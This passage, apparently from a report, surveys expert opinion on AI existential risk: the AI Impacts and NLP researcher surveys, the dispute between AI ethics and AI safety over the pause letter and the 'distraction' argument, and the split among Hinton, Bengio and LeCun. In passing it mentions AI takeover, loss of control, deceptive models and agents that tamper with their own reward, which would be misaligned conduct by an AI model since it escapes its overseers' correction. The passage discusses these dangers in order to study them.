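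Many respondents also accepted limits on their own work. Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of papers before publication, and people who knew more about AI safety were more likely to agree. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer took up such work. When Zhang and colleagues asked which of 13 issues companies and governments most needed to manage over the next ten years, the top five included bias in criminal justice, data privacy and mass surveillance. The survey described value alignment as AI systems being safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, and respondents rated it less important than the public did. This suggests that many of the 68% who wanted more safety work were thinking of making everyday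 systems more reliable.

In a companion paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), the median respondent gave the extremely bad outcome a 2% probability, down from 5% in 2016. The new survey also used an easier standard for human-level machine intelligence, which now required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. When the team scored the five outcomes from −2 to +2, the average expected outcome was 0.59, against 0.52 in 2016, and the difference was not statistically significant. The lower median is therefore weak evidence that researchers had become less afraid.

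These respondents' expertise in building AI systems did not make them good forecasters. In autumn 2019, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that an AI system would outperform professional game testers on all the Atari games in a standard test by 2024. DeepMind announced such a system in March 2020.

### The 2022 survey

In summer 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, AI Impacts repeated the 2016 questions, most of them with identical wording. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports contacting about 4,271 randomly selected authors from the 2021 conferences and receiving 738 responses (17%), some of them partial. The table compares the answers to the five-outcome question with the earlier ones.

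| Long-run effect on humanity | 2016 median | 2019 median | 2022 median | 2022 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 20% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 2% | 5% | 14% |

The columns of medians add up to less than 100% because only each respondent's own five answers had to total 100%. The typical respondent in 2022 was less hopeful than in 2016 but gave the worst outcome the same 5% probability.

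Answers varied widely around that median. A quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome no chance at all, while 48% gave it at least 10%. If another three in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled, so small changes in it between surveys mean little. The mean was 14% because some respondents gave much higher probabilities. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) shows every respondent's answers side by side for both years. Grace was most struck by a new "big black bar of doom" at the end of the 2022 chart, which represents respondents who gave the worst outcome a very high probability, a group that has little effect on the median.

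"Extremely bad" was vague, so AI Impacts added two direct questions and put each to a subset of respondents. The median probability was 5% that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 10% that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause the same result. Neither question included a deadline or an assumption that HLMI would exist.

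The second figure should not be higher than the first, because extinction through loss of control is one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts offers two explanations. Different people answered the two questions, only 149 for the first and 162 for the second, so the difference could be due to chance. Or people may find an outcome more believable when it comes with a cause, as they may rate "a flood after a dam bursts" as more likely than "a flood". Quoting the 10% as the view of 738 researchers also overstates the number who answered that question more than fourfold. On both questions, as on the five-outcome question, the typical respondent saw a small but real risk.

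Opinion on research priorities had moved much further. The 2022 survey restored the old definition of safety, and 69% wanted society to prioritise safety research more, up from 49% in 2016 by AI Impacts' revised count. A third of respondents chose "much more", compared with 14% in 2016. The 2019 figure was 68%, but only the 2016 and 2022 surveys used the same wording, so comparing those two gives much better evidence of a real rise. The rise doesn't show that individuals changed their minds. Machine learning had grown so fast that just a portion of the 2021 authors was more than twice as large as the whole 2016 list, and many of them were presumably newcomers.

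Answers on Russell's argument shifted in the same direction between 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents who saw at least a moderately important problem rose from 70% to 82%, and the share who placed it among the most important problems in the field rose from 5% to 21%. The share who considered work on it less valuable than work on other problems fell from 63% to 40%, but was still larger than the 27% who considered it more valuable. Most respondents in 2022 also thought the problem was harder than others in AI (57%, up from 33%).

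The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059, only two years earlier than the 2016 forecast. Most of the new support for safety research must therefore have come from something other than a belief that HLMI was about to arrive.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues thought

Michael, Holtzman and other researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, ran their own survey in May and June 2022. They borrowed the idea for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) from surveys of professional philosophers. Respondents first said whether they agreed with a statement, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Apple and the US National Science Foundation funded the work.

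The team sought responses from anyone with at least two papers in the past three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society. They counted 6,323 such people, of whom 327 (about 5%) completed the survey. Instead of mailing a full list of authors, as in the other surveys, the team advertised on the society's mailing list, on Twitter, in chat groups and with flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin, and sent personal invitations to senior authors. More than a third of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. Americans were 58% of respondents but 35% of the society's members, and researchers in China were 3% of respondents but 9% of members.

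Respondents' choices of charity offer weak evidence about their sympathies. The survey team gave $10 to charity for each of the 457 people, including some outside the target group, who picked one from its list. The donations imply that 165 people chose a fund run by GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists, and 114 chose the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. Respondents' sympathies evidently varied, though supporting a well-regarded charity doesn't make someone an effective altruist.

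One statement was that decisions by AI or machine-learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed. This result is hard to compare with the AI Impacts medians. "Plausible" sets no probability, so two people who both put the chance at 1% might answer differently. Most people might also survive a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that the comparison was too strong and that they would have accepted a milder one, so the team thinks 36% understates serious concern about harm from AI. Others disliked the word "decisions", because people choose the data, design and uses of these systems.

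Women (46%) and members of under-represented minorities (53%) were more likely to agree that a catastrophe was plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may doubt society's ability to manage dangerous technology because current systems harm them disproportionately. If so, experiencing near-term harms can make people more worried about catastrophe, although the statistical link was weak. Some 23% of respondents agreed that a catastrophe was plausible but still thought future NLP research would do good on balance.

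Respondents guessed fairly accurately that their field was split on AGI, which the survey left them to define. Some 58% agreed that understanding its potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and the guesses were divided in much the same way. The average guess was also about right for the share who thought governments should regulate NLP systems (41%), but 31% of respondents expected that share to be no more than 20%.

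On other matters they badly misjudged each other:

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |

The first of these was the largest error in the survey. In 2022 respondents thought that nearly half their colleagues held a strong version of the belief that larger models will keep gaining abilities, but only one in six did. The error bears on arguments about AI risk because that belief is a common reason for expecting dangerous systems soon. Respondents also underestimated, by more than 15 points, how many colleagues expected NLP research to do good in future (the actual share was 87%). Michael and colleagues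 suspect that outspoken people on social media had distorted respondents' picture of the field.

Part of the error may arise because people who don't know tend to guess near 50%, which is far off when opinion is lopsided. The respondents also weren't a random sample, so a guess that missed their answers might have been closer to the views of the whole field. Still, confidence did not predict accuracy. The 5% who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, 20.9 points, and those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5. A well-known researcher's claim that hardly anyone in the field takes existential risk seriously, or that nearly everyone does, is therefore weak evidence of what colleagues believe, however confident the researcher sounds.

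## The case for putting near-term harms first

The typical author in these surveys gave existential risk a small probability and wanted more safety research. Another group of outside researchers, most of whom study bias and accountability, holds that talk of extinction is itself harmful because it takes attention and money from people whom AI systems are already hurting.

### From face recognition to *Stochastic Parrots*

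This complaint predates ChatGPT. In 2016, Crawford and Calo, who had helped to organise four workshops on AI for the White House, argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use.

Two years later, *Gender Shades* (2018) gave critics a striking example of such a risk. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, and found that the programs got at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji published a second test in 2019, all three companies had sharply reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. Researchers had measured a harm, named the firms responsible and seen it shrink within about a year, and nobody working on superintelligence could point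 to a similar result.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes how researchers in this tradition, usually called AI ethics, also explain failures differently from alignment researchers. Suppose a hiring program prefers men. An alignment researcher might say the company gave it the wrong objective, such as imitating past decisions. An ethics researcher would ask why past decisions favoured men, who chose to automate hiring, and who is accountable to the women the program rejected. On this view, a system may cause harm even when it does exactly what its owner wants.

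In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues applied this way of thinking to large language models, which companies were making bigger every year. A "stochastic parrot" is their term for a program that strings words together according to patterns in its training text, without reference to meaning. They urged developers to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost first, to choose and document their training data carefully instead of "ingesting everything on the web", and to look for research directions other than ever larger models.

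The paper also led to a public fight with Google, where Gebru co-led the AI ethics team. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired her nine days before a conference accepted the paper, after she refused to take her name off it. Google maintained that she had resigned. A few months later it fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Many people who study present harms took the episode as evidence that companies cannot be trusted to police themselves, a view that many safety-focused researchers share.

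### The pause letter and the reply to it

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check them. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) stressed that the pause would not cover AI research in general or products already on sale.

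Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, and the letter's page now shows 31,810. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk both signed. Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, with about $4.2 million. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relayed a report that the early list included fake entries for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and for the Chinese president. The institute then began to verify new names. As with the milder letter of 2015, a signature doesn't show what the signatory feared. The letter contained four questions, about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation, and a person could have signed because of any one of them.

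The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* first, as evidence that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. The paper had argued nearly the opposite about intelligence, and its four listed authors replied through DAIR (2023) on 31 March.

They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. Talk of "powerful digital minds", they wrote, leads people to believe there is someone behind the text, trust it too readily, and blame the machine for what its builders did. They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, which they called a dangerous ideology. They said the letter ignored three present harms: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few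 hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and migrants facing automated border controls, to have a say, and did not want academics who depend on Silicon Valley money to decide for them. They were dismayed at how many computing professionals had signed the letter.

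Mitchell also objected on practical grounds, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She also said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The charge that the letter addressed none of the present harms is only partly fair. The organisers did not mention the workers who label data or the artists whose work companies had used, but they did raise propaganda and ask for liability. The two sides were also closer on policy than their tone suggested. Neither trusted technology executives to make these decisions, and both wanted developers to be liable and disliked the race towards ever larger models. AI researchers from outside the EA community were on both sides of the dispute. Gebru and Mitchell were on one side, along with the linguist Emily Bender, and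 Bengio was on the other.

### The distraction argument

The case for putting near-term harms first is that attention and money are limited, and talk of extinction draws them away from people whom AI harms now, many of whom belong to groups with little power. On this view, the present harms are documented while extinction is speculative, and talk of extinction also serves AI companies because it makes their products look powerful and delays accountability for existing faults. *Mind the Gap!* calls the result "deferred justice", in which fairness must wait until somebody deals with a danger that may never arrive.

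The argument depends on the claim that talk of extinction draws resources away from work on present harms. If concern about extinction adds to the total effort spent on AI's harms, or takes resources from elsewhere, people harmed today lose nothing by it. The last premise, that companies gain from such talk, can be dropped, since the talk could do damage even if no company gained from it.

The total attention available is less fixed than the room in any one minister's diary or on any one newspaper's front page. *Mind the Gap!* counted papers on AI safety and AI ethics at twelve large conferences and found 510 in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024. A field that more than triples in four years can add a subject without shrinking another, although the newer subject may still take people who would otherwise have joined the older one.

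### What headlines about extinction do to readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a prediction after seeing the data.

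Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the fourth read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

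The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings of *immediate* risks. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and some would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck, so they adjusted the p-values to account for this.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
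|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines crowded out other worries, the changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those is statistically significant. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study, the largest change in the table. Its p-value of 0.051 is too close to the 0.05 threshold to justify dismissing the drop. A better reason to doubt it is that Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement on a larger sample a few weeks later and found no drop. In every group of the third study, people also rated AI as both more able and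 more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which frightening stories push bias and job losses out of readers' minds. It is weaker evidence against the version that worries Gebru. The participants were paid members of an online panel who saw a handful of headlines once, not officials or grant-makers who had lived through a year of such coverage. They also rated each risk on its own scale, so they could rate both bias and extinction highly, whereas a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI has to choose. Hoes herself made a modest claim in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

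### Papers, culture and money

If the distraction happens among researchers, it might show in what they publish. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnar and the philosopher and computer scientist Atoosa Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of academic literature in November 2023, followed up references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers on AI safety. They sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example how to stop a classifier from failing when some of its training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own reward signal, and contained the few papers about existential risk.

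"AI Safety for Everyone" concludes that most peer-reviewed safety research deals with practical faults in current systems and continues an old tradition of safety engineering, as in aviation or medicine. It argues that treating AI safety as a synonym for preventing extinction puts off researchers who don't share that fear and gives sceptics a reason to resist safety measures they would otherwise accept.

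Their method partly produced this result. They searched for papers on AI or machine learning containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a routine term in machine learning for coping with messy data. Many researchers who write such papers don't think of themselves as working on AI safety. The search also left out forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, most preprints, and much of what AI companies publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps, which matter a great deal because people who work on existential risk often publish there. The review also doesn't show how much research on bias and accountability exists alongside safety research, because "fairness" and "bias" were not among the search terms.

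*Mind the Gap!* compares the amount of safety and ethics research in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. It classes 45% as pure safety, 46% as pure ethics and the rest as mixed, using keyword lists and then a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This suggests that safety has not displaced ethics at these conferences. But three of the twelve venues specialise in ethics or security, so the near-equal split partly reflects the choice of venues, and the study omits preprints.

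Counting papers does not show how money is divided between the fields. One laboratory may spend $50 million on a safety project that yields three papers, while a lecturer with no grant writes three on bias in lending. Ahmed and colleagues' (2024) study of the safety field's culture gives more direct evidence about funding. It describes how large donations helped to build the field, including those of the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed in 2022 until his company went bankrupt that year. It also shows how career advice turns students' interest into jobs, through which the community's ideas reach companies and governments. But the study deliberately excluded the AI ethics community, so it cannot show whether the money and people entering AI safety were drawn away from AI ethics.

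To show that talk of extinction takes research money from near-term harms, one would have to know what funders would otherwise have paid for. A funder guided by effective altruism that had never heard of AI risk would probably have spent the money on malaria or pandemics, which would not have helped people harmed by a biased hiring program. But a government research council or a company may fund its safety and fairness programmes from the same budget. A proper test would follow such funders over time and see whether those that took up existential risk cut their funding for work on present harms, compared with similar funders that did not. None of these four studies does this, so the claim remains unproven, though it is plausible for some funders.

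### Documented harms and speculative ones

By 2023, faulty face-recognition matches and fake videos had already hurt identifiable people, while the case that AI could cause human extinction rested on argument and on the opinions of people who disagreed with each other. A Nature editorial that June argued that people should stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today.

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, appeals to the ordinary risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Aircraft designers, for example, plan for engine failures that most passengers will never experience. By that standard, a critic who wants to dismiss extinction has to show that it is extremely unlikely, not just call it speculative. Few of the AI authors surveyed up to 2022 would have called it extremely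 unlikely.

But the principle only helps decide when a danger deserves attention, not how much to spend on it, and people can imagine more catastrophes than any budget could cover. A funder also needs to estimate what the next million dollars would achieve. The record on near-term harms is mixed. The face-recognition companies fixed much of the fault once researchers had published it. But *Mind the Gap!* also reports engineers' complaints that writers on ethics ask for "justice" or "inclusivity" without explaining what anyone should change in the model. Even a thoroughly documented harm can be hard to reduce, while there may be a cheap first step toward addressing a speculative one, such as testing whether models follow their instructions.

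The premise is a good reason to fund work on present harms generously and to demand better arguments from people who predict extinction. By itself, it doesn't show that work on extinction risk should wait, as its proponents conclude. According to later surveys, most researchers worry mainly about present and near-term harms, but that doesn't by itself show that work on extinction risk should wait either.

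### Who gains from talk of extinction

An essay in Undark, a science magazine, asks why the people who build and sell AI are leading the warnings about its dangers. One answer it offers is that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than dealing with the harm its products do now. The question became more pointed in May 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction.

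Hoes and Gilardi did not design their experiments to test this suspicion, but the results give it some support. People who had read the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. A warning about a product's power can therefore make it seem more powerful, though these results don't show whether it makes anyone more willing to buy the product.

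The pause letter is hard to explain as marketing, because a halt on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have hurt the leading companies most, and the audits and liability it proposed would have added to their costs. Musk's motives are more suspect, because he had left OpenAI on bad terms and was setting up a rival company. Mitchell charged that the letter's framing benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which is a narrower claim than saying it benefited the industry.

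A person's motive for making a claim also has no bearing on whether it is true. Tobacco companies had a strong motive to deny that smoking causes cancer, and researchers refuted them with evidence of what smoking does to the lungs. If an AI executive exaggerates a danger, it makes sense to look for someone who has examined the same question and has no financial stake in the company. This is one reason the opinions of outside researchers carry so much weight in this dispute.

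### The charge of ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most sweeping criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Torres once belonged to the longtermist movement and now attacks it. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping schools of thought: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of most of these schools look forward to a future in which technology transforms humanity or carries it into space.

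Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas provide much of the motive for building AGI, and that they descend from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, which sought to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They see the same discriminatory attitudes today in systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the makers of those systems use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They recommend that developers stop trying to build a system that can do everything and instead build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety tests.

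That last point does not depend on the history. A program that reads mammograms has a specific job, so a hospital can test it on scans with known results, but nobody can draw up a complete list of tests for a system meant to do anything a person can. Someone who fears extinction could readily accept this advice, which is stricter than the pause letter's because it would rule out AGI permanently rather than for six months.

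The critics' historical argument is easier to dispute, because worry about existential risk from AI goes back to Turing, Wiener and Good and so can't be just a product of effective altruism. An idea's origins also don't settle whether it is right. Some early statisticians were keen eugenicists, for example, but people who study racial bias in algorithms use those statisticians' methods every day.

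Another objection is that the acronym groups people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible with people who want governments to ban it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, quotes Torres's answer that accelerationists and effective altruists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". That may be true of some leading figures, who disagree mainly about how to reach the same utopia, but it doesn't fit a worried researcher who only wants her grandchildren to live in a world much like this one.

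The criticism is strongest when it describes institutions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who want to keep the word "safety" for everybody, acknowledge that its association with these movements has made relations between researchers divisive and sometimes unhealthy. Whatever she thinks of the risk, a computer scientist may well stay away from a field whose conferences, jobs and grants all seem tied to a particular philosophy.

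### Proposals to drop the division

Some researchers think the division between near-term and long-term concerns is misplaced. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the two are connected. How governments handle privacy or self-driving cars now will shape the rules, habits and public trust in place when more powerful systems arrive. Research on making a system explain its decisions may help a rejected loan applicant today and an inspector of a far more capable system later.

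Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), pointing out that "long-term" can refer to four separate things: how advanced the AI system is, how long its effects last, how uncertain the claims about it are, and how extreme the harm would be. A risk can be long-term in some of these senses but not others. For example, a government that used existing face recognition to make itself impossible to remove would do lasting and extreme damage without any advanced AI. Two researchers who object to "long-term risk" may therefore seem to agree while rejecting different claims, one objecting that the evidence is thin and the other that superintelligence is far away.

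In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh names one way present harms might become existential. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, from an accumulative one, in which manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. If accumulative risk is serious, work against disinformation or concentrated power also reduces existential risk, and much of the disagreement over priorities disappears.

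Some of the disagreement would remain even if near-term and long-term work shared one name. Cave, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Prunkl and Whittlestone all worked at centres that study extreme risks or the long-term future of AI, and a sceptic might see their attempts to connect the two camps as a way to win critics over to their side. A funder with one grant to give would still have to choose between an audit of welfare software and a study of deceptive models. Researchers who want to unite the field also disagree about how to define it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard that as one of two trends that wrongly narrow the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, including work on bias and privacy.

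Co-authorship patterns suggest that safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately, though some collaborate. *Mind the Gap!* found that 83% of the co-author links it analysed stayed within safety or within ethics, and that 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. Yet it classed 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection as mixed, because their work matched both safety and ethics keywords. Two papers that share a keyword may have little else in common, so this figure probably overstates how many people work on both. Even so, it fits poorly with the picture of two hostile camps created by the exchange over the pause letter.

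## The public split among leading researchers since 2023

In 2023 leading AI researchers began to argue about whether the danger of extinction is real, whereas the dispute over near-term harms was mostly about which problems deserve attention. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. By that summer Hinton and Bengio were warning that their own technology might end humanity, while LeCun called the idea "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). All three had built their reputations without help from effective altruism, so ties to the movement don't explain why they disagree.

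### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton left a senior job at Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). He had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, according to MIT Sloan's report on a talk he gave that May.

Hinton's main reason was a difference between computers and brains. A neural network stores what it has learned as a list of numbers, the strengths of its connections. A company can copy that list onto a thousand computers, train each copy on different texts and then merge the changes, so that every copy gains what the others have learned. People cannot copy the connections between their neurons, so they have to pass on their knowledge slowly in words. Hinton was also struck that language models stored far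 more facts than any one person with far fewer connections than a brain, which suggested to him that they might have a better way of learning. Time magazine estimated that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and that AI systems might have as many in less than five years. Hinton had thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he now guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

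Bengio changed his mind about AI risk because of ChatGPT. In July 2024 he wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that before its release most AI researchers, himself included, had not expected such abilities for decades. He also said in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that he had already read books on AI safety but had not taken the arguments seriously until he thought about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. So his opinion drew on safety-focused writers' arguments, but ChatGPT's abilities and fear for his family persuaded him.

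Both men were surprised by how soon powerful machines might arrive. That is alarming only to someone who also thinks such machines would be hard to control, and LeCun, who had watched the same systems improve, did not.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio has since retreated. In U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, Hinton says that people may be able to keep smarter machines benevolent, "But maybe not", and urges young researchers to notice how few people work on control. Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (October 2026) described LeCun as the only one of the three who was not deeply concerned. Bengio now asks for more than he did in 2023, when he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, an interview given after the AI company Anthropic's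 stock-market listing, reports that he wants companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems. He told CBS that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier. He also helps to run LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI.

### The statements of 2023 and 2025

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received grants from Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence statement that called on the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training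 a system by reward), and professors from Chinese universities also signed.

Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the largely sceptical AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009, also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. He may not have changed his mind, since in 2015 he already thought researchers should study even a slight risk of losing control of AI.

LeCun, Andrew Ng and Gebru did not sign, nor did the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. The absence of these five is informative because they had all publicly criticised such warnings, whereas most researchers who did not sign had probably never been invited. Meta's leaders were also missing, according to the press release.

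Unlike the open letter of 2015, the statement mentioned extinction, so a signature is better evidence of concern. But it doesn't show that the signer expected extinction. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed and then explained on his blog that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and did not believe that AI would make humanity extinct. The statement also gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it.

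The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, released the more demanding *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. A government could satisfy the 2023 statement by paying for research, but to satisfy this one it would have to outlaw what several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build.

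Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the first. According to the Future of Life Institute newsletter, some researchers at their companies signed the second, as did Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches in Beijing. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The total is nearly useless as a measure of expert opinion, because most signatories have no training in AI.

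The institute still used the list that way. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence "and experts want to ban it". The 95% comes from a poll in which 5% supported the present lack of regulation, and some of the others may have been undecided or wanted only mild rules. Several hundred volunteers can't speak for all experts either. Russell was more careful, saying that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think might cause extinction.

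### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the two sides met in Toronto for one of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after the speeches. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said that they might change their minds. Afterwards, support stood at 64%. The side that gains votes wins, so the Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) page records a victory for the sceptics with a swing of three points. This is weak evidence of who argued better, because the voting system failed and the organisers collected the second vote by e-mail, so the change may only reflect who replied. Nearly two thirds of those who replied still agreed with Bengio. The vote also doesn't measure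 what AI researchers think, since the voters were people who had bought tickets to a debate in Toronto.

LeCun and Mitchell were sceptical for different reasons. LeCun expected machines to surpass people eventually but trusted engineers to keep them under control. Mitchell thought such machines were so remote that discussing them was ungrounded speculation that distracted from present harms.

### LeCun on the wish to dominate

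LeCun thinks people who fear a machine takeover are attributing human instincts to machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans seek power because they evolved as social animals competing for rank. In their view, intelligence alone does not produce this drive, so a machine would want to dominate only if somebody built that desire into it.

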